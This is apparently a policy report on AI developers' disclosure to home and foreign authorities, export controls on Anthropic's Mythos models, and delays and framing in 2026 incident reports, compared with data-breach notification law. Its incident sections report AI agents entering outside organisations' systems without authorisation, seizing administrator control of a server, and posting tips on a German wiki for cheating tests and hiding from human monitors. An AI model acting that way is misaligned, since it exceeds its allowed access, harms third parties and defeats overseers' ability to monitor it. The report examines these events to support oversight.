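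The US government lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to approved organisations, all American, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On 30 June it removed the remaining restrictions, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations for the time being, as Techzine notes in *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

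In June the EU seems to have lost only an offer of access, though several accounts, including Chatham House's, describe it as having lost access itself. *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (MLex, 2026) quotes the Commission's confirmation on 1 July that Anthropic's invitation "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access".

The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August. On 10 September the Commission announced that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. ENISA did not have the newer Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released to approved partners on 1 September. According to a Financial Times report summarised in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, UK AISI had not received it before release either, the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute until launch. Comparable US organisations had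 received it. Anthropic has not publicly explained the decision.

The export controls can explain little of the delay by themselves, since they were in force for only 18 of the 156 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the confirmation of ENISA's access. Anthropic's own reluctance, informal pressure from Washington and unfinished security arrangements in Europe must account for most of the rest, but nobody has published enough to show how much each contributed. It is also unclear what the August powers contributed. TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* points out that the Commission has not revealed whether pressure produced the agreement or it would have happened anyway.

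### Why a developer might choose to share less abroad

A foreign authority usually has less leverage than a home regulator. Whether reporting is in a developer's interest depends on the chance of discovery and the penalty for concealment, and both tend to be lower abroad. The EU's AI Office could not fine developers until August 2026. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* that an official there complained in March that larger providers were hesitant to share information, even through the summary of training data that the AI Act requires. Some smaller providers had been forthcoming.

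This is what one would expect from a duty without a penalty. It is weaker evidence that being a foreign authority matters, because the official did not compare what the same companies were telling their home governments. The remark also came from only one side of the relationship, when the office had an interest in prompting companies to prepare for August.

The power to punish can also make a developer more guarded. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, reports that AI companies are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. A research body that finds a bad result may call the company and have the problem fixed, whereas the AI Office can respond to the same result with an order or a fine. So the powers that let the office compel reports may reduce what companies volunteer. The net effect should depend on whether the office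 uses those powers.

The home government can also offer more in return. RUSI argues that a company known for giving Washington early access may gain an advantage for government contracts, and that being a "trusted partner" has commercial value. Since June 2026 Washington has also been able to offer relief from its own restrictions. In a letter described by DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to address security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity to the US government. Anthropic thus accepted a new duty to report at home to get its product back. The EU's comparable leverage is access to its market, but before August the AI Office could not order a general-purpose model withdrawn from it.

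A developer may also fear a leak. Details of a training method could help a rival, and details of how a model breaks into computers could help a hostile state. Every additional recipient adds to the risk, including the developer's own government. But a developer that already reports to Washington can reasonably question whether also reporting to Brussels is worth the added risk.

Staff and facilities affect how serious that risk is. The AI Office had more than 140 employees in June 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to figures from the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds. These figures don't cover security clearances, so they don't show whether the office has enough people to handle the most sensitive material. The facilities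 are not yet ready. Techzine reports that a secure European testing platform is due by the end of 2026, and the European Commission expects a separate evaluation capacity to be operational in 2027.

If foreign authorities were more capable, developers would have one less reason to refuse them, though it may not be the decisive one. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, considers UK AISI more capable overall than its American counterpart, yet Anthropic did not send the UK institute Mythos 5.1 before release.

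### Trade secrets

Trade secrecy is usually a reason a developer chooses not to disclose information, although it is often presented as a legal barrier. The company owns the secret and can choose to show it to an authority in confidence. Gauci, a Maltese lawyer, makes this distinction in *Secrecy Without Oversight*. Publication can destroy a trade secret's value, but confidential disclosure to an authority preserves it unless the authority leaks the secret.

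Article 78 of the AI Act is meant to balance the two interests. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary and must keep it confidential, but confidentiality must not hinder effective enforcement. Gauci argues that the balance favours companies in practice, because a company can simply assert that something is secret and the authority then has to fight for its right to see it. He proposes giving companies 30 days to justify each secrecy claim, after which the authority would see the material in a secure setting. He made this argument before the AI Office could demand anything from developers of general-purpose models, so it is an untested prediction about them.

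The EU's highest court took a harder line on commercial secrecy in a February 2025 ruling on Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company that had cited such secrecy when it refused to explain an automated decision. The court held that trade secrets don't justify a blanket refusal, and that a court or supervisory authority, rather than the company, must decide what the law protects. An AI developer could argue that the ruling doesn't apply to Model Reports because it concerned an individual's rights under data protection law. That argument looks difficult, since an authority bound to confidentiality is a safer recipient than a member of the public.

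### When a developer is not allowed to share

Export controls are the clearest prohibition. Under US rules, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology counts as an export, even inside the United States. The June directive therefore ruled out inviting European testers to San Francisco as a workaround.

The directive suspended access to the models themselves, and the letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), removed the need for a licence to export or transfer Mythos 5 to approved organisations. Neither quoted passage mentions incident reports or test results, so Anthropic could presumably have kept sending the AI Office facts about both models, although a cautious lawyer might have advised against sending detailed technical findings. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations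 at any time, so a foreign authority can't be sure its access will last through a long evaluation.

A developer's claim that export controls constrain it can be true even when its competitors are not constrained. In June 2026, while Anthropic was under export controls, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber and announced wider partnerships with organisations in the EU and several allied countries. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on a test of reproducing known software vulnerabilities, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) could not establish why the government treated the two companies differently. An official who checked Anthropic's claim by looking at OpenAI might have wrongly concluded that Anthropic was inventing its constraint.

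Omissions are harder to detect when the findings are classified. A developer's cleared staff could learn from a classified US government test that their model has a dangerous ability, and US law could then prevent them from including the result in a Model Report. The EU's Code of Practice asks for outside evaluators' reports, so the developer might have to leave a gap it couldn't explain. No such case has become public, but secrecy would hide one if it had happened.

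Political pressure may discourage American developers from sharing information with foreign authorities, even where no rule forbids it. The US government has urged other countries to avoid the EU's approach to AI regulation, according to Axios's *EU tech chief*, and CAISI's official tasks include guarding against burdensome foreign rules. No published order forbids American developers to cooperate with Brussels, but a company that has seen the government disable a competitor's best models may hold back without one. UK officials reportedly saw the withholding of Mythos 5.1 as falling into line with the administration. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called it "just the start of what is to come". The UK government responded that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release the week before, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK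 safety testing body*. Because one model was withheld and another supplied within days, it is too early to call this a policy.

### Chinese limits on disclosure abroad

Chinese law restricts disclosure more directly. Article 36 of the 2021 Data Security Law forbids organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without approval from the Chinese authorities. In serious cases, the fine can reach 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000), and the company can lose its business licence. The EU's AI Office investigates and fines companies, so it would probably count as a law-enforcement body. A Chinese developer that received a formal request from the Office for internal test records would then need the Chinese authorities' permission to answer it fully.

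Foreign authorities can download many Chinese models and test them as they like, but how much they see of a developer's internal records depends on the Chinese government. This is roughly the opposite of the problem the Commission had with Mythos.

Export controls could also make access harder. If Beijing restricted the transfer of unreleased models, a foreign authority might be unable to install one on its own secure machines, though it could still test models already released for download.

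### What Washington gets

CAISI has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024, which Axios reports are continuing under updated terms. By 5 May 2026, when it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on leading models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements allow classified testing, and evaluators from other parts of the government can take part. The count includes evaluations done before and after release, and it does not measure how much developers told CAISI beyond what its testers found themselves.

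If a developer uses the full 30 days of voluntary review under the White House order of June 2026 and shares with foreign authorities only afterwards, the review process gives the US government a month's lead over them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that the administration had reviewed GPT-6 Astra under a voluntary process, telling Axios, "But we of course did it."

The AI Office has published no comparable count, and its director was still reporting unsuccessful talks the day after CAISI's announcement. Unlike CAISI, the AI Office is foreign and can fine companies, and either difference could explain the contrast. Two other bodies help to separate these explanations.

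| Authority | Position towards US developers | Can it fine them under AI law? | Access reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Home | No | More than 40 evaluations by May, some of unreleased models |
| UK AISI | Foreign | No | Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra; tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch; no Mythos 5.1 before release |
| ENISA | Foreign | No | GPT-6 Astra about a week after release; Mythos 5 after five months |
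| AI Office | Foreign | Yes, since August 2026 | No access to Mythos by May |

UK AISI is foreign but has often received about as much information as CAISI. This suggests that a developer's wariness of regulators may matter as much as whether a body is foreign. Four bodies are too few to establish this, and CAISI poses more of a threat to developers than it appears to in the table, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed the export controls on Anthropic.

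Home governments also hear more from third parties. The Commerce Department acted in June after Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, raised concerns about ways around the safeguards, according to Axios. Both the US government and UK AISI had helped test those safeguards in the weeks before launch, but the information that prompted the intervention came from another American company, which would have been less likely to alert a foreign authority.

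### Where foreign authorities do well

In May 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model that could find and exploit software flaws. The offer came in a letter from George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led OpenAI's side of the talks. ENISA later received GPT-5.6-Cyber and then GPT-6 Astra, as Newman (2026) reports in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*. OpenAI had a commercial reason to offer access while its main competitor was publicly refusing to, so competition gave the EU access that it could not yet legally require. But the offer doesn't show that OpenAI would be equally open about a finding that embarrassed it.

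The British case is a stronger counterexample, because the cooperation has lasted longer and gone deeper. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* reports that in October 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both described working with UK AISI as well as CAISI to strengthen their safeguards, and that UK AISI said the developers were providing deep access to their systems. Pinsent Masons reports that in 2026 UK AISI tested models with some of the developers' cybersecurity safeguards disabled. Foreign status alone evidently doesn't prevent deep access. But the arrangement is voluntary, and, as the Mythos 5.1 case showed, a developer can make an exception without giving a reason.

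Developers may disclose more to foreign authorities than to home regulators. No US federal law requires incident reports equivalent to the EU's, or anything like the Code of Practice's Model Reports. CAISI may therefore have tested a model more thoroughly than anyone in Brussels while holding fewer of the developer's own documents about it. Disclosure can also be useful without access to the model. Sioli told the Parliament in May that her office had no access to Mythos, but that its analysis had already found significant capabilities in the model.

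### How well the gap has been established

The gap in access is clearest when sharing is voluntary and the home government regards the model as a security asset. It is probably wider if the foreign recipient can punish the developer or lacks a secure place to test. It narrows when a competitor offers more, or when the recipient has worked with the developer for several years. Binding reporting duties can close or reverse the gap in disclosure if developers comply and their home government doesn't forbid them to report.

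These conditions come from a few cases, nearly all involving models with strong hacking abilities, and the press covered the disputes much more than the routine handovers. GPT-6 Astra allows the best comparison across authorities. The US government and UK AISI both examined it before release, and ENISA had it about a week afterwards, so the EU's delay was short and the UK had no obvious disadvantage. Mythos suggests a delay of months, so an average of the two would mean very little.

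Nobody has published a measurement of how much less developers tell foreign authorities than home regulators. Measuring this would require a dated list of what one developer told each authority about the same model, but most of these documents are confidential. A foreign authority could partly measure the gap by asking developers what they have already given their home government and which law prevents them from sharing the rest.

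## What AI developers' own reports have left out, delayed or framed

Most of what developers send to governments is confidential, so outsiders mostly have to assess what developers publish. Public reports are an imperfect guide to private ones, since a company may tell an authority things it would keep from rivals. But the two kinds of report overlap, as in the reports OpenAI writes for the EU and California.

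### How many claims a reader can check

In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined whether a reader could confirm 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers, using only what the developer had released alongside each claim, and graded the claims on a six-field reproducibility rubric. Only 13 claims (21%) were directly verifiable. The others failed mainly because the wording was ambiguous, the test procedure was incompletely described, or readers lacked access to the context in which the test took place.

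A developer can write, "Our model refuses 98% of requests for help with cyberattacks," without saying which requests the testers used, how many times they tried each one, or whether a partial answer counted as a refusal. A reader would need to know all of this to check the claim.

The audit shows that readers must take 79% of the sampled developers' claims on trust, though those claims may still be true. The sample is also small, and even if Chaudhury had drawn the claims at random, the true share that can be verified could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 33%. A foreign authority, unlike the public, can ask what "refuses" meant or request the test questions, but it first has to notice that this information is missing.

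Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* covers a larger sample of 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that runs standard tests on many models. Mahule rated 38.1% of the claims as well supported and 20.1% as unsubstantiated, with the rest in between. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

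These figures aren't directly comparable with Chaudhury's, because the two studies used different scales. HELM's reports also come from outside testers, which may have made the overall picture look better than developers' own documents would. But the result for safety claims is discouraging, because these are the claims a foreign authority most needs to rely on.

### Whether developers kept their promises

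*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies on eight promises that developers made in 2023. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The average there was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

The scores reflect only what companies had disclosed publicly. A zero for security could mean that a company protects its weights badly, or that it protects them well but withholds the details to avoid helping thieves. An authority that can promise confidentiality could find out which by asking the company.

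Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes findings on four developers by the Midas Project, a watchdog group that looks for breaches of companies' own safety policies. The clearest example of framing is OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, a model it released in February 2026 and classed as highly capable at cyberattacks. OpenAI's policy tied that class to safeguards against a model acting deceptively or sabotaging research. In the report's introduction, OpenAI said it was "activating associated safeguards", but on page 29 it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the policy's standard.

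According to Fortune's *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law* (2026), OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the policy but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI said the extra safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work autonomously for long periods. Gallagher notes that OpenAI says it has no robust way to measure that ability. The dispute matters legally because California's SB 53 forbids misleading statements about compliance.

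Google's case is closer to delay. On 12 February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model, and the mode's score on a test of abstract reasoning rose to 84.6%, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new safety evaluations after any material increase in performance. A spokesperson first said that the older evaluations applied, and later that Google had done additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think was already running on the new model, which would mean users had it for seven days before its model card appeared.

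xAI had set a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the rule didn't apply to coding models.

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate, less detailed policy for complying with the law, so its fuller commitments remained voluntary. In February 2026 it also dropped its promise to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, wrote that the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think Anthropic gave in to that pressure, but his account still supports the economists' prediction that a company has more reason to slant a finding when admitting it would be expensive.

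All of these cases come from a critic that was looking for failures, so they don't show how often companies keep their promises. But they reveal a weakness in any system that checks developers against their own policies, which is that a company can pass by interpreting a policy narrowly or rewriting it.

### The incident reports of 2026

Incidents test developers' candour more than product launches do, because the news is nearly always bad. In 2026 several developers admitted that their AI models had entered or misused other organisations' systems during training or testing. Most of these models were working as agents, carrying out tasks on their own.

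Most of the Hugging Face dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the breach. The wiki dates come mainly from SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

| Event | When the company knew | Report to an authority | Company's publication | Who published first | Omitted, late or framed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents misuse RubyGems, May | Not stated | No formal EU report by 18 September | By 12 September | Outside researchers, 11 September | Omitted from formal reporting; framed as harmless |
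| OpenAI agents fill a German wiki, 24 May to 22 June | Probably by 21 June | Accounts conflict; no date disclosed | 5 September | Outside researchers and Reuters, 4 September | Late; framed as research |
| OpenAI models breach Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July | Warning signs from late May; own role on 20 July | EU told, apparently on 20 or 21 July | 21 July | Hugging Face, 16 July | Prompt about the breach; late about the warning signs |
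| An Anthropic model enters three organisations' systems, by July | Not stated | EU told, apparently before publication | By 31 July | Apparently Anthropic | None established |
| A Google model enters three companies' systems | Not stated | Not stated | 18 September | Apparently Google | Possibly late; framed as the model's mistake |

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI acted quickly once it realised that its models were responsible. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose AI was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. A security alert on 19 July led its staff to discover its models' role on 20 July. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and published its first account on 21 July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach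 caused by one of its models*.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) confirms that OpenAI also told the AI Office about its incident, but the date is less certain. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, an anonymous web page, quotes a Commission official who said on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission of their incidents before these became public. If so, OpenAI must have given notice on 20 or 21 July, because it didn't know of its role any earlier.

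OpenAI was slower to disclose the warning signs. In late May an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June responders traced suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test, and the staff on call let the test continue. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal server. It took the server offline and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. These details came out in the technical report in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

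OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' communications at the time. It concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. This account is plausible, and it describes ignorance among leaders more than concealment. But the deadlines in the EU's Code of Practice start when a developer becomes aware of an incident. If junior staff see a problem and their managers don't hear of it, the company can report late while believing it reported on time.

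OpenAI also changed how it described the model mainly responsible. In July it called the model "an even more capable pre-release model", but in August it called it an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. Both descriptions may be defensible, but "pre-release" suggests a product on its way to market, while the later wording describes a model that EU law is less likely to cover. OpenAI also left one affected service unnamed and set the scope of the outside review it commissioned from the research groups METR and Redwood Research.

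### The German wiki and RubyGems

OpenAI's agents left about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German programming site that hardly anyone had edited for a decade. They exchanged test answers, as well as tips for cheating and hiding their behaviour from human monitors. Visitors from OpenAI's network first appeared on the site on 21 June, and the agents stopped editing the next day. This is strong circumstantial evidence that somebody at OpenAI knew by then. The company confirmed the episode on 5 September, 76 days after those first visits and one day after researchers and Reuters exposed it, but has not said when it found out.

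*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that unnamed employees told Reuters executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressed anyone, but that doesn't settle the complaint about executives. Nolan also reports that two members of Congress had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, says the company refused to answer.

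OpenAI said it had treated the wiki as a research finding rather than a security incident. It had traditionally reported misalignment, its term for behaviour that departs from what people intended, in research publications. The Hugging Face breach went through the usual process for security incidents because it had compromised the security of two companies.

The distinction is real, since nobody has shown that the wiki episode caused measurable harm. It explains why OpenAI issued no security notice, but not why it published no research note about the wiki. The company pointed to similar behaviour it had already described in its research on coding agents and its safety notes for GPT-5.6, but a reader of those documents would not have known that thousands of posts had appeared on somebody else's website.

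OpenAI also announced an internal model's success about two months before it disclosed that the model had shown unwanted behaviour during internal use. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, according to OpenAI's account, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*. The quoted passage doesn't say when the unwanted behaviour occurred, so OpenAI may have discovered it after the announcement rather than deliberately delayed disclosing it.

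Public reports don't establish whether the EU received a report from OpenAI on its agents' takeover of a German wiki. On 7 September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told journalists, "We have indeed received an incident report," according to The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). That article, The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* all took him to mean a report on the wiki. The Next Web adds that he refused to say when OpenAI had sent it. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, states that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach and not the wiki incident. Regnier's quoted words don't name the incident, so he may have meant the earlier report on the Hugging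 Face breach.

The date of OpenAI's report would show whether EU law achieved anything in this case. If OpenAI reported in June or July, officials knew about the wiki long before the public did, but if it reported after 4 September, the reporting duty gave them only information that was already in the news.

The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026) reports that RubyGems, a public library of code for programmers, stopped accepting sign-ups for four days in mid-May and deleted over 500 malicious files. Outside researchers linked the activity to OpenAI's agents on 11 September, and OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used the site. It said the agents were only trying to do "harmless tasks" and gather public information, and that it couldn't confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. "Harmless" describes the agents' purpose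 but leaves out the effect on the site. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's reporting looks better, though the evidence is thinner. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of the company's models gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations. Anthropic seems to have been the first to disclose this. The evidence that it told the Commission before the public is the official's remark of 31 July. Constantin also relays a report that the AI Office found the documents Anthropic and OpenAI had voluntarily given it insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

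Google disclosed on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Google said the model had believed it was acting within the scope of the test. This may well be true, but it emphasizes the model's mistake rather than the controls that should have contained the model.

Meta made a similar admission in August, so four developers disclosed such incidents within about nine weeks. The Hugging Face breach may have prompted the others to search their old logs and find incidents they had missed. Or they may have already known and waited until an admission would no longer single them out. The publication dates fit both explanations, but an authority could distinguish between them by asking each company for the first internal record of its incident.

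### Whether the AI Act covers unreleased models

Some of these reports may have been voluntary even in the EU. Lawyers disagree about whether Article 55's duty to report serious incidents applies to a model that never reached the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic as a test of this question.

On the narrow reading of the Act, an unreleased model could break into a company during a test without creating any duty to report under Article 55. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as "placing on the market". The Act also exempts research, and lawyers cited by Constantin argue that this exemption covers testing.

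The Commission takes the broad view. It told Soares that developers must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, across a model's "entire lifecycle", from the start of its main training run until its retirement. This fits the purpose of the rules better, since a dangerous model can do damage before anyone sells it. But several of the AI Office's strongest powers, such as restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, are written for models already on the market. Gori sees no clear consensus on how these powers apply to models still in testing.

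The Hugging Face breach doesn't settle the question because it involved two models, mainly the research prototype but also GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had begun to release. Even a court that preferred the narrow reading could therefore find that OpenAI had a duty to report. A breach by an unreleased model alone would be a harder case. Herbosch argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

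Even if the Act covers unreleased models, OpenAI could argue that the wiki incident was not serious enough to report. The Code of Practice sets deadlines for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts fits neither category cleanly.

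While these questions remain open, a developer can send the AI Office a report without conceding that it had to. Officials are better off with such a report than with none, but the uncertainty makes late or incomplete reports harder to punish. It also leaves the duty to report weakest in the months before release, when early warning would be most useful. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Nolan that the transparency laws passed so far in the US wouldn't cover these events.

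### OpenAI's disclosure framework

When OpenAI confirmed the wiki episode, it said that it and other AI developers "do not yet have a clear standard for how to report misalignment", according to Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026). This was only partly true, because OpenAI had signed the Code of Practice, which sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, and its own *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on reporting critical safety incidents externally. But neither document gives a clear rule for strange behaviour that does no measurable harm.

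OpenAI promised a framework for such cases within weeks and published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* 11 days later, on 16 September. It sets out which examples the company will report, how it decides, and what each report will contain. OpenAI also released six reports with it, covering unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. This is a change from November 2025, when the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no information about any framework at OpenAI for reporting serious incidents.

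The framework is voluntary and OpenAI chooses which cases to report, so readers can't tell whether the six reports cover nearly everything it saw or a small selection. But OpenAI has said in advance what it will disclose. If outsiders find an unreported case that meets the published criteria, it will be harder for the company to argue that there was no agreed standard. A foreign authority could make better use of the framework by asking OpenAI for a list of every case it considered, including those it didn't publish.

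## How long companies wait under notification deadlines

Whether a company reported an incident late depends on when the counting starts. OpenAI confirmed its agents' takeover of the German wiki 76 days after visitors from its network first appeared there, but the legal questions are when the company understood what had happened and whether it then had to report it. Data-breach laws have raised the same questions for two decades, and the evidence on delay is much better for data breaches than for AI incidents.

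The time between an incident and public knowledge of it has four intervals:

1. From the event until the company detects it.
2. From detection until the company decides that it must report the event.
3. From that decision until the company notifies the authority.
4. From notification until the public learns of the event.

Suppose an intruder copies a company's customer records on 1 March. An engineer notices on 1 May, the company's lawyers conclude on 1 June that the law requires a report, and the company notifies the authority on 4 June. The company can truthfully say that it reported within three days of that conclusion, but the report came 34 days after the engineer noticed and 95 days after the theft.

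### Which interval each deadline covers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a company 72 hours "after having become aware" of a breach to notify the data protection authority (quoted in *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches*, 2024). A company that takes longer must explain why. European authorities treat a company as aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has compromised personal data, so the 72 hours start after a short investigation, partway through the second interval.

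In 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule that gives listed companies four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident after they determine that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The rule tightly limits the third interval, between determination and disclosure. For the second interval, between discovery and determination, it requires only that companies make the determination "without unreasonable delay". There is no fourth interval, because the report is public.

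US health organisations have up to 60 days from discovery to report a large breach of patient data to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The clock starts earlier than the SEC's. According to the law firm Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations*, it starts when the organisation first knows of the incident, even if it isn't yet clear whether it counts as a breach. The limit therefore covers the second and third intervals together. Sixty days is an outer limit, so an organisation that has all the facts by day 20 may break the rule by waiting until day 60.

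State deadlines vary in length and starting point. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026) counts 20 states with numeric limits of 30 to 60 days for telling consumers, while the rest use phrases such as "without unreasonable delay". According to *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (2023), Oregon allows 45 days from when a company discovers a breach or is told of it, while Delaware allows 60 days from the "determination" of a breach. A Delaware company that investigates for a month before determining that a breach occurred may therefore have three months in all.

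None of these laws sets a deadline for detecting a breach, which can take longer than all the later steps combined. The Washington State Attorney General's Office measures the time from the start of a breach to its containment. The average rose from 139 days in 2018 to 277 in 2019, mostly because organisations took longer to discover breaches.

### How long companies take

*The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches* cites US evidence, mainly from published notification letters, that companies on average took the maximum time legally allowed before telling the people affected by a breach.

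The health data look similar. Organisations took an average of 54.5 days to notify HHS after discovering a breach in the first half of 2017, down from the previous year, according to figures from the monitoring firm Protenus reported in the trade publication HIPAA Journal. Organisations disclosed 31 breaches in January 2017, 40% of them after the 60-day limit.

HIPAA Journal's *Concerning Healthcare Data Breach Reporting Trend* describes a tendency in recent years to wait the full 60 days. An average just below the limit doesn't prove that organisations wait for the last day, since a mix of quick and very late reports could produce the same figure.

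Delays are longer for ransomware, in which attackers lock a victim's data and demand payment. According to HIPAA Journal, the research firm Comparitech studied 2,600 US ransomware attacks since 2018 and found that victims took an average of 4.1 months to report a data breach. Legal organisations averaged 6.4 months. Healthcare was the fastest sector, although one orthopaedic practice took 38 months to send its notification letters. Victims usually learn of ransomware when they receive the demand, so most of this delay probably comes after detection. The average for 2024 was only 3.7 months, but it will rise as the slowest victims report, and early averages for AI incidents will be too low for the same reason.

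Some companies also choose which day to announce a breach. Jens Foerderer and Sebastian Schuetz examined more than 8,000 breaches at listed US companies between 2008 and 2018, according to the Technical University of Munich's *Companies report data leaks on heavy news days* (2022). They measured how much other news the *Wall Street Journal* carried each day and isolated the part that companies could have predicted, for example from the dates when many firms publish quarterly results. Their paper, *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions* (2022), reports that companies announced 4.44% more breaches when the predictable amount of other news was one standard deviation higher. The pattern was stronger for severe breaches and those with internal causes.

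The estimated median loss in market value was $347 million on a day with average news and $85 million on a day one standard deviation busier. But the news has only a small effect on when companies announce, with about 104 announcements on busier days where one would expect 100. If announcing on a busier day saved a typical company $262 million, many more companies would probably do it. Perhaps most companies don't plan this way, or the estimate overstates what they gain.

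Other companies say nothing until an outsider finds the attack. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), by Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne, covers 276 cyberattacks on listed US companies between 2010 and 2015. The companies disclosed 143 themselves and kept 47 secret until outsiders discovered them. The remaining 86 were immaterial. Share prices fell by an average of 0.72% in the month after a company disclosed an attack, and by 3.56% after outsiders exposed one.

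They also estimate that companies disclose an attack once investors think there is a 40% chance that one has happened. In their model, investors mark down a company that has disclosed nothing by the chance that it is hiding an attack multiplied by the average loss from hidden attacks. Companies disclose losses smaller than this markdown and hide larger ones. If disclosed losses are spread evenly from zero up to the markdown, the markdown is twice their average, or 1.44%. Dividing this by the average hidden loss of 3.56% gives a chance of about 40%.

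This figure depends heavily on assuming an even spread. The comparison between disclosed and withheld attacks is more robust, but the sample can include a withheld attack only if somebody eventually found it. If severe attacks are harder to keep secret, the comparison overstates how much worse the withheld ones are. Even so, the comparison gives a regulator reason to suspect that the incidents it hasn't heard about are worse than those it has.

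### Whether deadlines shorten the wait

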